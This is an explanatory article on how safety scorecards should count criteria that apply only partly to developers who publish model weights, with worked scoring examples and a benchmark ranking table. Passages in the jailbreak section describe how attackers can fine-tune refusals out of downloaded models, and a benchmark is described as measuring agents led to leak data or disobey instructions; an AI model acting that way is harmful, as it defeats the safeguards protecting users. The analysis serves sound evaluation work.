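# Handling not-applicable criteria when scoring open-weight AI developers

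## What changes in a safety scorecard when a model's weights are public

An AI safety scorecard is a published comparison of how AI developers handle the risks of their models. An outside organisation draws up a list of criteria, gathers evidence on each company, and combines the company's scores on the criteria into a percentage or a letter grade. Some criteria concern precautions that only a company running its own service can take, such as watching for customers who misuse the model. Several developers let anyone download their models and run them elsewhere, and for those models such criteria apply only partly or not at all. The rater still has to decide how to count these criteria, and that decision can change a developer's rank even if its conduct stays the same.

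### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

A trained language model consists of its weights, a very large collection of numbers that hold what the model has learned, and the code that runs them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls the weights particularly relevant for governance because anyone who has them can adapt the model to a new purpose. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's built-in refusals.

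A hosted model stays on computers that the developer controls. Users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Every prompt and answer passes through the developer's systems. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says. The term is less demanding than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none of them came with the required account of training data.

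Open-weight models are close enough to the best hosted ones that a rater can hardly leave them off a safety scorecard as too weak to matter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026. It scored 337 on an index of general capability, a level that a hosted model from Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The best hosted model by then scored 368.

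A developer that publishes a model's weights loses much of its control over the model. It cannot see the prompts people give to downloaded copies, filter the answers, or suspend a user's account. It also cannot recall the model, because people can copy and share the files indefinitely. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old copies.

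The developer keeps all these powers over any service it runs itself, and many developers of open-weight models run one. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, as a hosted service on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. For those ten days, K3 was an ordinary hosted model. Such mixed arrangements make it harder to decide whether a criterion applies.

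### Four ratings

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest of the current ratings, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts give each company a letter grade in each domain, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the overall grade is the average of the six domain scores. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and Mistral the lowest, an F.

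SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies' frameworks, and the scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The scores cover what companies had committed to on paper, which may differ from what they do.

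The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) measures how much companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each adequate answer. The average score was about 41, and IBM's 95 was the highest in the index's history.

AI Lab Watch (2025) is a one-person scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman. In July 2025 it covered seven companies in seven categories with fixed weights, from 27% for risk assessment to 6% for planning. Stein-Perlman describes the weights and many of the scores as judgment calls, and writes in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that the site is mostly a collection of information.

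The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and part of its evidence on technical research from AI Lab Watch, so agreement between its ratings and theirs is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Of the nine companies FLI rates, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their strongest models private, while Z.ai and DeepSeek are open-weight developers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) names Z.ai's GLM 5.3 among the most capable open models, and Mozilla uses DeepSeek's V4-Pro as the open model in a comparison with a Google model.

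The other four need checking model by model. Wan and colleagues sorted companies by their flagship models of May 2025. Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 had open weights, while Mistral and xAI offered theirs only through an API. That list is now out of date, because it also classes Amazon as an API developer, and on 1 December 2026 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the leading American open-weight model. A rater therefore has to record the release status of a particular model on a particular date. Moonshot, whose model leads the open-weight field, appears in neither the FLI index nor the FMTI.

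### Four criteria before and after release

Developers' own safety policies show why publishing a model's weights disrupts a scorecard so much. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that for models with dangerous capabilities, developers promise to secure the weights against theft and to add safeguards to the deployed service. The post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* explains why a developer needs both. If a model could help an extremist make a biological weapon, the developer has to block that help on the API and keep the extremist from getting the weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can download them, so a filter on the API stops only the people who don't.

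**Misuse monitoring on an API** begins with the developer's logs, which link each request to an account. Software checks prompts, answers or both, often using a classifier, a model trained to separate harmless text from suspect text. Staff can then examine flagged accounts and look for patterns across weeks of use that no single prompt would reveal. When someone else runs a copy of the model on their own computer, the developer receives no data and has no log to search. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, acknowledges this problem and, as Özcan and colleagues report, encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to businesses that build on the model.

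AI Lab Watch limits its misuse prevention category to "deployments via API" and gives it 12% of the total weight. Stelling and colleagues use a wider category of deployment measures, such as input and output filters, usage monitoring and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, so that safeguard is included in every download until someone trains it away. Filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers. A single criterion can therefore cover some safeguards that are lost on release along with others that survive it.

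**Jailbreak robustness** is resistance to prompts that trick a model into answers it should refuse. An attacker on a hosted model must get past a filter on the prompt, the model's trained refusals, and a filter on the answer, and risks losing the account after repeated attempts. When someone publishes a jailbreak that works, the developer can change the filters for every user. A downloaded copy has only the trained refusals. The attacker can try any number of prompts unobserved, or fine-tune the refusals away, which Özcan and colleagues say takes minimal cost and effort. They also cite research in which users weakened a model's safety training by accident, in ways that standard evaluations often missed.

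A tester can still run a jailbreak benchmark on an open-weight model, but the score describes the weights as the developer shipped them, while a hosted model's score may also reflect the rest of the deployed system. Similarly, Mozilla notes that two leading hosted models enter its capability comparison as deployed systems with fallbacks. The jailbreak criterion therefore still applies after the weights are released, but it covers less of what an attacker can do, and two developers with equal scores may not offer equal protection.

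**Usage-based enforcement** means acting against people who break a developer's rules of use. The developer publishes an acceptable use policy, detects violations, and then warns the user or limits or closes the account. Wan and colleagues have separate indicators for the uses a policy forbids, the methods of enforcement, and statistics on how often the developer enforces it. When the weights are public, the list of forbidden uses remains unchanged as part of the licence, but enforcement becomes a legal matter. The developer has to learn of the violation from someone else, identify the person responsible and find a court with power over them. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly put to Chinese military use although the licence prohibited it. Statistics on enforcement could still exist for such a model, but they would count lawsuits and letters,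 and a low count would be weak evidence of how much misuse there was.

**Security of the weights** covers the measures that keep outsiders, disloyal staff or the model itself from copying the files: tight limits on access, monitoring of the internal network, and hardware that makes bulk copying difficult. Stelling and colleagues call these containment measures. The matching FMTI indicator concerns whether the developer discloses the steps it takes to prevent theft or unauthorised public release. Once a developer has chosen to release the weights publicly, anyone can download them, so guarding the published files no longer protects anyone.

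The security criterion still partly applies to a developer that publishes its weights. The weights were secret until the day of publication, and a thief who took them a month earlier would have had the model before the developer had finished its safety tests. The developer may also hold unreleased models, or training code that it never publishes. AI Lab Watch's security category covers code as well as weights, and is written with a future in mind in which AI greatly speeds up research. A company that publishes today's model might well want to keep secret a later model that could do this.

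### What a blank cell can mean

Releasing a model's weights is only one reason a score might be missing. The same blank or zero can represent at least four different situations.

| Meaning | What is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The developer could not meet or fail the criterion in any meaningful way | Suspending the account of someone who runs a downloaded copy |
| Not disclosed | The developer may have done the work, but outsiders cannot see it | Spending on the security of weights, which companies rarely reveal |
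| Not tested | Nobody has run the test, so there is no result | How far a model helps a novice to cause serious harm, where nobody has run a trial |
| Failed | The criterion applies, and the evidence shows that the developer falls short | No published safety framework, where the criterion calls for one |

The wording of a criterion can change which row a case belongs in. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) found that none of the nine companies it scored had run human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether access to a model makes people better at causing harm, on the flagship models in its index. If the criterion is how much uplift a model gives, the answer is missing because nobody tested it. FLI's indicator is instead whether the company runs such trials, so all nine fall short.

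Raters often cannot tell whether a developer has poor practices or just discloses little. The Future of Life Institute says it finds this hard because it relies mainly on public information, so it does not try to assess what companies spend on protecting weights. Its reviewers split over the same problem in the governance domain. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

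Some scales by design give the same score for different reasons. In SaferAI's scoring, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% means that the framework does not mention the principle. A developer might have left the principle out because it does nothing about it, because it does the work without documenting it, or because the principle makes no sense for a model that anyone can download. Wan and colleagues score whether a developer measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and its test questions. No company earned that point, and a zero could mean either that the company never measured the overlap or that it did not disclose the result.

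The evidence is against treating every zero for an open-weight developer as "not applicable". In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five open-weight developers are ahead of the eight closed ones overall and in every domain. Seven of the indicators cover monitoring after deployment, including procedures for reporting flaws and misuse incidents. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored zero on all seven and IBM scored full marks, although all three had published their flagship's weights. IBM had the advantage of writing its own submission, while the index team compiled the other two from public sources. But IBM's score shows that a developer of an open-weight model can satisfy those indicators, so inapplicability does not explain the other two developers' zeros.

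AI Lab Watch gives Meta, DeepSeek and xAI 0% for security preparation. Meta and DeepSeek had published the weights of their flagship models by then, while xAI offered its own only through an API. xAI's zero means that it had no visible plans to protect weights that were still secret. The zeros for Meta and DeepSeek might mean that they had no visible plans to protect the weights of future models, or might partly reflect that their current weights were already public, and the score alone doesn't show which.

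### Notation

Suppose that a rater has sorted the cells and knows which criteria do not apply to a given developer. Two quantities then describe the developer's position. Let the weights of all the criteria on the scorecard add up to 1 (these are weights in the ordinary sense of shares of a total, and have nothing to do with a model's weights). The inapplicable share, ω, is the combined weight of the criteria that do not apply. The applicable score, D, is the developer's weighted average on the rest, from 0 to 1:

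D = (sum of weight × score over the applicable criteria) ÷ (1 − ω)

An invented scorecard with three criteria shows how this works for a developer that only publishes weights and runs no service:

| Criterion | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Misuse monitoring on the API | 0.2 | not applicable |

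Here ω = 0.2. The applicable criteria earn 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.52 points out of a possible 0.8, so D = 0.52 ÷ 0.8 = 0.65. The scoring rules differ in how they treat the remaining 0.2. Scores missing for reasons other than inapplicability don't change ω. If this developer had just not disclosed incidents, for example, that criterion would still count as applicable. For a hosted model to which every criterion applies, ω is 0 and D is the ordinary score.

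How easily an outsider can work out ω depends on the rating. Each of the FMTI's 100 indicators counts for 0.01, so five inapplicable ones give ω = 0.05. In AI Lab Watch, misuse prevention and security carry 12% each, so a rater who judged both wholly inapplicable to a developer would get ω = 0.24. In the FLI index, an outsider can calculate ω only for whole domains, because each domain counts for one sixth of the overall score but reviewers weigh the indicators inside it as they see fit. If every reviewer weighted the nine indicators under Current Harms equally, each would count for 1/54, about 0.019.

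## Deciding whether a criterion applies

The inapplicable share ω depends on which criteria the rater marks as not applicable, so the rater needs a consistent way of deciding. Four questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

1. What does the criterion rate: a model, a service or a company?
2. Does the developer also run a service with the same model?
3. Does the criterion apply for part of the model's life?
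4. If some of the criterion does not apply, did circumstances cause that, or did the developer's own decision to release the weights?

Questions 1 to 3 determine how much of the criterion applies. It **applies** if the developer could meet or fail all of it, **applies in part** if the developer could meet or fail only some of it, and **does not apply** if there is nothing to meet or fail. Question 4 affects how much allowance the developer deserves, not how much of the criterion applies.

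### A model, a service or a company

A jailbreak benchmark rates a model, because a tester can run it on the weights alone, while a default privacy setting belongs to a service and a whistleblowing policy belongs to a company. The Future of Life Institute's index covers all three and sometimes combines them in a single cell. One indicator is watermarking, which means identifying AI-generated content with visible or hidden marks. Meta's column is headed Muse Spark, the company's flagship, but the evidence listed there is that the Llama 4 models cannot generate images and that Meta labels realistic images made with its Meta AI assistant. Image watermarking does not apply to Meta if the scorer considers Llama 4, but it does apply, and Meta does it, if the scorer considers the assistant.

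The wording of a criterion often settles whether it applies. Wan and colleagues ask for the split between consumer and business use "across all distribution channels for which the developer has usage data". Downloaded copies send no data back, so this indicator leaves them out, and an open-weight developer with an API can earn the point the same way other developers do. Their indicator on geography covers "all forms of downstream use", which includes people running copies at home, so no developer of an open-weight model could answer it from its own records. Where the wording is unclear, the rater should choose a reading before looking at any company and use it for all of them.

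### The developer's own service

A developer that publishes a model's weights can also host the model. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had all released the weights of their strongest models when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence, and all three also run services. According to the institute's privacy notes, DeepSeek and Z.ai train on users' prompts by default, and so does Mistral, except for customers of its enterprise chat product and its paid API. A company that can use prompts for training can also search them for signs of misuse, so the criterion still applies to these companies. If a rater finds no sign that one of them monitors prompts this way, the company has either failed the criterion or not disclosed its practice.

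Monitoring covers only the use that passes through the developer's servers. Someone else may run the model on their own computer, or a cloud company may host it and hold the logs. Nobody can count what people do with downloaded copies, so a rater can say that monitoring applies in part but not what share of all use it covers.

The rater also has to check that the service runs the model in question. If a company publishes one model and hosts another, monitoring the hosted model does nothing about misuse of the published one. In that case, a criterion about the company would still apply, but one about the published model would not.

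### Before and after release: the EU Code

Weight security is the clearest case of a criterion that applies for only part of a model's life. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to protecting their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. This duty lasts until a model's parameters (here, its weights) are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted".

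This condition applies to each model separately, so publishing one model's weights ends the duty for that model but not for an unreleased successor. A developer that intends to publish weights must still protect them until it does. Moonshot, for example, planned to host Kimi K3 for ten days before publishing its weights. Under the Code, it would have had to protect them throughout development and for those ten days.

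The same commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, probably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. A company that has never published any weights can also qualify, since its hosted model becomes exempt if another company publishes the weights of a better one. The clause does not specify how to measure capability, so evaluators could disagree about models that are close in capability to the best downloadable one.

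The Code has no such end point for safety measures. Signatories must choose safeguards that suit the way they release the model and that hold up against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. They must also monitor the model after putting it on the market, including in any of their own products that use it. For use elsewhere, the Code's examples include watching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people are using the model. Open weights make all this harder, but the monitoring measure does not exempt them.

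A separate rule covers the decision to release. A signatory may put a model on the market only after judging its risks acceptable, and otherwise has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since nobody can recall downloaded weights, a developer that plans to publish them has to get this judgment right beforehand. The Code therefore ends the security duty once the weights are published, but only for a developer that has already had to justify publishing them.

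The chapter is a useful template for raters, though it binds few companies. It covers only the most advanced models, and signing is voluntary. The chairs who led the drafting expected the underlying legal duties to fall on about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text.

### Counting a criterion that applies in part

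The notation from the previous section needs a small extension to handle partial cases. Let *a* be the applicable fraction of a criterion, with 1 for a criterion that applies in full and 0 for one that does not apply. Then:

ω = sum of weight × (1 − a)

D = (sum of weight × a × score) ÷ (1 − ω)

The score here is the developer's score on the part that applies. If every *a* is 0 or 1, these definitions match the earlier ones.

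In AI Lab Watch, deciding which criteria apply to DeepSeek can change ω from 0.24 to 0.04. A rater who excused DeepSeek from both misuse prevention and security would get 0.24, as in the previous section. But the misuse category covers only deployments via API, and DeepSeek has an API, so that category applies in full. Security has 12% of the total weight. Suppose the rater divides it into three equal parts: guarding weights before release, guarding unreleased models and code, and guarding weights that are already public. Only the last part does not apply, so *a* is two thirds for security and ω = 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.04.

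The equal thirds are made up, and a real rater would also have to make up a split. It is often simpler to read the criterion as covering only the part that applies and keep its full weight. In the example, ω would then be 0. Splitting makes more sense when the parts already have their own scores. For example, the FMTI has separate indicators for a usage policy and its enforcement, so the rater can apply the test to each.

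### Circumstance or choice

Some criteria fail to apply for reasons unrelated to publishing weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises made to the United States government, most of them in 2023. One promise was to watermark AI-generated audio and images. Anthropic had no models that produced either, so the scorers gave it the points by default. Another was to secure model weights, which the study describes as a poor fit for signatories that mostly do not develop models.

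Anthropic has no image generator, so no Anthropic images can be mistaken for photographs, and the risk is absent along with the criterion. This is true even though Anthropic could have built one, which in a loose sense makes its exemption a choice too. A developer that publishes weights loses the ability to monitor misuse, but the misuse remains possible. Question 4 is therefore easier to answer when phrased as whether the risk disappeared along with the criterion or only the control did.

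**The case against any allowance** starts from the fact that the developer knowingly gave up monitoring, which would have worked if it had kept the model on its own servers. Özcan and colleagues argue that a developer should release weights only when it has credible evidence that the risks are manageable. They show that developers can hold back, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it delayed a planned open-weight model, citing safety concerns. They also note that release can serve a company's interests, for example by increasing demand for its other products. On this view, a developer that takes the benefits of release should also accept the lower score.

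Excusing open-weight developers from a misuse-monitoring criterion also creates a bad incentive. A developer that scores low for poorly monitoring its hosted model could escape that score by publishing the weights and closing its service. Its rating would then rise just as it gave up its remaining control over the model. The reason for the lack of monitoring also makes no difference to someone harmed by misuse.

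A scorecard should not count the same decision many times. Suppose one scorecard has a single criterion for hosted controls, with a weight of 0.05, and another has four: input filters, output filters, usage monitoring and account bans, each with a weight of 0.05. If inapplicable criteria score zero, a developer that publishes the model weights and runs no service loses up to 5 points out of 100 on the first scorecard and up to 20 on the second for the same release. The second penalty is larger only because the rater divided the controls more finely, so the difference doesn't measure how dangerous the model was.

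Repeated zeros also hide differences among open-weight developers. One company might test a model for months and publish the results before releasing it, while another releases a similar model with hardly any testing. Both would get zeros for hosted controls, which would pull their totals closer together.

Existing ratings already count the release of weights more than once, sometimes as a strength and sometimes as a weakness. Open weights earn a point in the FMTI. The Future of Life Institute counts them as a weakness in its fine-tuning indicator but as a benefit in its privacy indicator, because people can run the model without sending their data to anyone.

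The reply is persuasive only if the scorecard includes a criterion that judges the release decision. Such a criterion could ask whether the developer tested the model as an attacker would modify it and published its reasons for going ahead. If this criterion has enough weight to matter, a rater can mark the lost hosted controls as not applicable without any further adjustment. The Code works roughly this way, since a company must justify the release before its security duty ends. Without such a criterion, an allowance means that release doesn't lower the developer's score, and the objection about incentives still holds.

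### Results for the four example criteria

The table gives the result of questions 1 to 3 for three kinds of developer. The last column covers developers that keep the rated model's weights private and offer the model only through their own service.

| Criterion | Publishes weights, runs no service | Publishes weights, also runs a service | Hosts the model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitoring on an API | Does not apply | Applies to the API | Applies |
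| Jailbreak robustness | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Usage-based enforcement | Applies in part | Applies in part | Applies |
| Security of the weights | Applies in part | Applies in part | Applies |

**Misuse monitoring** is the only one of the four criteria that can be entirely not applicable, and only for a developer that runs no service. For a developer that runs one, the criterion applies in full if it is about monitoring on the API, and in part if it is about monitoring misuse of the model wherever people run it. None of the nine companies in the FLI index can claim a full exemption, because the three that have released their strongest models all run services.

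**Jailbreak robustness** applies to open-weight developers because it rates the model, and a tester can try to jailbreak any model. These developers may score lower because attackers have direct access to the weights, but they can still pass or fail. The Code also supports applying the criterion by asking for safeguards that resist both jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. A criterion that rated the filters around a hosted model would be handled the same way as misuse monitoring.

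**Usage-based enforcement** partly applies. The developer can enforce its licence in court and close accounts on any service it runs, but it cannot revoke access to a downloaded copy.

**Security of the weights** applies until the weights are published. If the criterion rates the company, it also continues to apply to unreleased models. The White House study shows how the unit of rating can lead scorers to misapply this criterion. The promise on security covered only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, but Wang and colleagues scored such indicators on each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. Meta's main models at the time, the Llama series, had public weights, so the rule, taken literally, meant scoring Meta on a model that the promise did not cover. Meta scored 0% on security, as did Stability AI, another company known for open models. Nine other companies also scored 0%, so a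 lack of public evidence may explain much of the result, but the scorers should first have decided whether the criterion applied to Meta.

Every cell not marked "applies" is that way because the developer decided to publish. The answer to question 4 is therefore "choice" for all of these cells, and the developer's claim to an allowance depends on whether that choice is scored elsewhere on the scorecard.

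### Mixed product ranges and the flagship rule

Many developers cannot be sorted into open and closed because they release some models and withhold others. Raters usually handle this by scoring only the flagship, the company's most capable or most prominent model. The table compares the flagships chosen for the FMTI in May 2025 with those in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 list of which companies protect or release the weights of their most advanced models.

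| Company | FMTI flagship, 2025 | FLI flagship, 2026 | Other open-weight models FLI mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 (closed) | Opus 4.7 (closed) | None |
| OpenAI | o3 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | gpt-oss |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 (closed) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | Gemma 4 |
| xAI | Grok 3 (closed) | Grok 4.2 (closed) | Grok 1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 (open) | Muse Spark (closed) | Llama 4 |
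| Alibaba | Qwen 3 (open) | Qwen 3.5 Max (closed) | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series |
| Mistral | Medium 3 (closed) | Large 3 (open) | None |
| DeepSeek | R1 (open) | V4 (open) | None |
| Z.ai | Not rated | GLM-5 (open) | None |

Three of the eight companies in both ratings changed category. Meta and Alibaba went from open to closed, and Mistral went from closed to open. Six of the nine FLI flagships are closed, but five of the six companies that make them have also published weights for other models. The sixth, Anthropic, has no open-weight model in the list.

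Meta's case shows how the flagship rule affects which criteria apply. With Llama 4 as the flagship, weight security and usage-based enforcement apply in part. With Muse Spark, they apply in full, as does any criterion about monitoring. Changing the flagship doesn't change anything for people who already have Llama 4, which FLI records as having no tamper-resistant safeguards. The change also affected the evidence. FLI had no results for Muse Spark on any of its four sets of safety benchmarks, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run such tests on Llama 4.

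Alibaba is harder to judge because its current models include both open and closed ones. The company keeps its Max models on its own servers but publishes the weights of other models from the same Qwen generations. A rater who looks only at Max will treat Alibaba as a closed developer. The same problem arises with OpenAI and gpt-oss, though open models are a smaller part of what OpenAI offers.

Wang and colleagues had good reasons for rating flagships. The White House promises focused on each company's most advanced model, and many companies build most of their AI products on it. They acknowledge that the promises may also cover other models. A weaker model usually does less damage in the wrong hands. But if it is open, it may more easily escape the company's control, because the company can monitor or withdraw its hosted flagship but not copies of an open model.

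A workable compromise is to run the test on both the company's flagship and its most capable open-weight model. If the results differ, the scorecard can show both. Five companies on FLI's 2026 list would then get a second line. Reporting both results would also reduce the incentive to keep one slightly better model private so that the whole company is rated as closed.

The rater has to record exactly which models they chose. The FLI report marks Meta's frontier weights as protected in its fine-tuning table, but as available for private hosting in its privacy table. These entries lead to opposite answers about whether weight security still applies. Model versions also differ between tables. The fine-tuning table names Grok 4.2, GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max, while the benchmark tables have results for Grok 4.3, GLM 5.1 and a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max.

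### Who decides, and on what evidence

Developers should not decide which criteria apply to them. If the rater leaves inapplicable criteria out of the average, a developer raises its score each time it is exempted from a criterion on which it would have scored below its own average. Companies can also judge themselves generously, as the White House study shows. Meta said that publishing material about its models met its promise to share safety information with other companies and governments. Wang and colleagues did not count this as sharing, because they gave credit only for information that was not already public.

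Companies need a chance to respond, since they know things that outsiders do not. Wan and colleagues sent each company its provisional scores and allowed a week for a first reply. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 19 indicators, and their final scores were almost 10 points higher. Most of that increase reflects better information, but it also shows how much a company can gain by engaging with the rater. The rater should therefore publish a reason for each exemption it grants and offer the same exemption to every company in the same position.

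Independent raters disagree about which criteria apply to which companies. In the White House study, two scorers working separately gave the same score in 75.6% of cases. According to the study, a main source of disagreement was uncertainty about how the promises applied to particular companies. The FMTI's scorers used indicators with detailed notes and an example of an acceptable answer, and they agreed in 89.4% of cases. The two studies scored different things, so the gap is only weak evidence that clearer criteria help scorers agree, but it is consistent with what the White House scorers reported.

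The Future of Life Institute leaves more to individual judgment. Its seven experts weigh the indicators within a domain as they like. One expert could ignore an indicator for DeepSeek because its model weights are public, while another counts it as a failure. Readers would not know, because the institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential. The institute could prevent this inconsistency by deciding which indicators apply before it sends out the grading sheets.

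A fair procedure would have two people run the test separately before anyone scores the company, so that neither knows how the answer will affect the ranking. They would assume that a criterion applies unless the evidence shows otherwise. FLI already has a rule of this kind. If a company says nothing about releasing its frontier weights, the institute treats them as not public, so a company cannot avoid a criterion by staying silent.

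Most of the evidence is easy to find. A dated download page shows that the weights are public and since when. API documentation and a privacy policy show that the developer runs a service, and usually which models are on it. Where the rater has to rely on the developer, the rater could follow the FMTI, which gives credit to a developer that lacks some information if the developer says so and names the party that has it. For example, an open-weight developer could say that it has no usage logs for copies hosted by cloud companies, and name the companies.

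If a signatory departs from one of the Code's listed security measures, the Code requires it to put in place an alternative that achieves the same objective, and to explain in writing to the EU's AI Office why the alternative does so. A rater could require a similar explanation from any developer that claims an exemption.

To be fully exempt from a company-wide security criterion, a company would need to show that it has no unreleased models or code worth stealing. This is the hardest claim to check because outsiders cannot verify it, and any developer still training new models will find it hard to argue. The rater can safely reject the claim unless the company has stopped developing models.

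## Dropping the criterion from the denominator

The simplest way to handle a criterion that doesn't apply is to leave it out. The developer's final score is then D, which was 0.52 ÷ 0.8 = 0.65 for the invented developer in the first section. This rule is also called renormalisation, because the rater rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1 again. Testing counts for 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 instead of 0.5, and incident reporting for 0.375 instead of 0.3.

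### The hidden guess

Dropping a criterion looks like a way to avoid judging it, but it has the same effect as filling the gap with the developer's own average. Suppose the rater gives a score of *x* to everything that doesn't apply. The total is then:

total = (1 − ω) × D + ω × x

The total equals D if and only if x equals D. In the example, a score of 0.65 for misuse monitoring adds 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 to the 0.52 points already earned, for a total of 0.65.

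Two developers that do no monitoring can therefore get very different credit for it. One that averages 0.9 on everything else in effect gets 0.9 for monitoring, while one that averages 0.3 gets 0.3. The average is a fair guess if developers that are careful in one area tend to be careful in others, and if the dropped criteria are about as hard as the rest. A rater can check how hard a criterion is by looking at the scores of the developers it applies to.

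### Within a domain or across the whole scorecard

The rater also has to decide where the freed weight goes. It can go to the other criteria in the same domain, or to every remaining criterion on the scorecard. The two versions can give quite different totals, as a second invented developer shows:

| Criterion | Domain | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitoring on the API | Deployment | 0.2 | not applicable |
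| Published usage policy | Deployment | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Risk assessment | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If the rater keeps the weight within the deployment domain, the usage policy counts for 0.4 and the total is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the rater spreads it over the whole scorecard, the usage policy counts for 0.25 and testing for 0.75, so the total is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65, which is nine points higher on a 100-point scale for the same evidence.

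In general, let W be the weight of the affected domain, *d* the developer's average on what remains of that domain, and *r* its average on the rest of the scorecard. Then:

whole-scorecard total − within-domain total = ω × (1 − W) × (r − d) ÷ (1 − ω)

Here that is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.09. Spreading the weight over the whole scorecard helps developers that do worse in the affected domain than elsewhere and hurts those that do better.

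Keeping the weight within the domain is usually the better guess. It fills the gap with the score on related criteria (0.2 here), and a developer with a poor usage policy would probably not have monitored misuse well either. But a single criterion can gain a lot of influence. Here, the usage policy counts for twice as much as the rater intended. If nothing in the domain applies, the weight has to go to other domains.

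The structure of a scorecard often determines where a dropped criterion's weight goes, without anyone deciding it. The Future of Life Institute averages six domain grades, so when a reviewer ignores an indicator, its weight stays in its domain. In the FMTI, a rater who dropped five of the 100 indicators and divided by 95 would spread the weight of those five over the whole index. A rater should choose where the weight goes before scoring any developer, because otherwise nine points could depend on a choice made after seeing the results.

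### A missing benchmark result

A table in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index shows how dropping a criterion can change a ranking. It contains results from six safety tests, collected by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, on which lower scores are better. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-max-preview has no result on one of them, Agent Red Teaming, which measures how easily attackers can get an AI agent to do things like leak confidential information or disobey its instructions. Qwen's published average covers five tests, while the averages for the other seven models with results cover all six.

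This is a missing result for a closed model and is unrelated to open weights, since the test applies to hosted models too. Qwen's cell in the table reads "N/A", but in the terms used earlier it belongs under "not tested" or "not disclosed". The arithmetic is the same as for a criterion that doesn't apply.

| Model | Agent Red Teaming | Published average (rank) | Average on the five shared tests (rank) |
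|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 34.8 (1) | 32.9 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5 | 42.3 (2) | 42.4 (3) |
| Grok 4.3 | 90.1 | 47.1 (3) | 38.5 (2) |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.8 | 54.5 (4) | 50.3 (4) |
| Qwen3.6-max-preview | none | 56.3 (5) | 56.3 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 57.7 (6) | 55.6 (6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9 | 60.2 (7) | 54.1 (5) |
| Mistral Large | 90.9 | 69.3 (8) | 64.9 (8) |

Qwen is fifth of eight on the published averages, ahead of Gemini and DeepSeek. On the five tests that all eight models took, it is seventh, behind both. Its own average is the same in both columns, but the other models' averages no longer include a test on which most of them did badly.

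Six of the seven models with an Agent Red Teaming score did worse on it than on their other five tests, and the average gap across all seven was 23 points. Dropping the test in effect gives Qwen a 56.3 on it. A score above 64.5, which five of the seven had, would have put Qwen behind Gemini, and one above 79.8 would have put it behind DeepSeek too. With the average gap of 23 points, Qwen's six-test average would have been 60.2, level with DeepSeek. Nobody knows what Qwen would have scored, and a result below 45.5 would have put it fourth, but its published fifth place assumes a score that looks generous given how the other models did.

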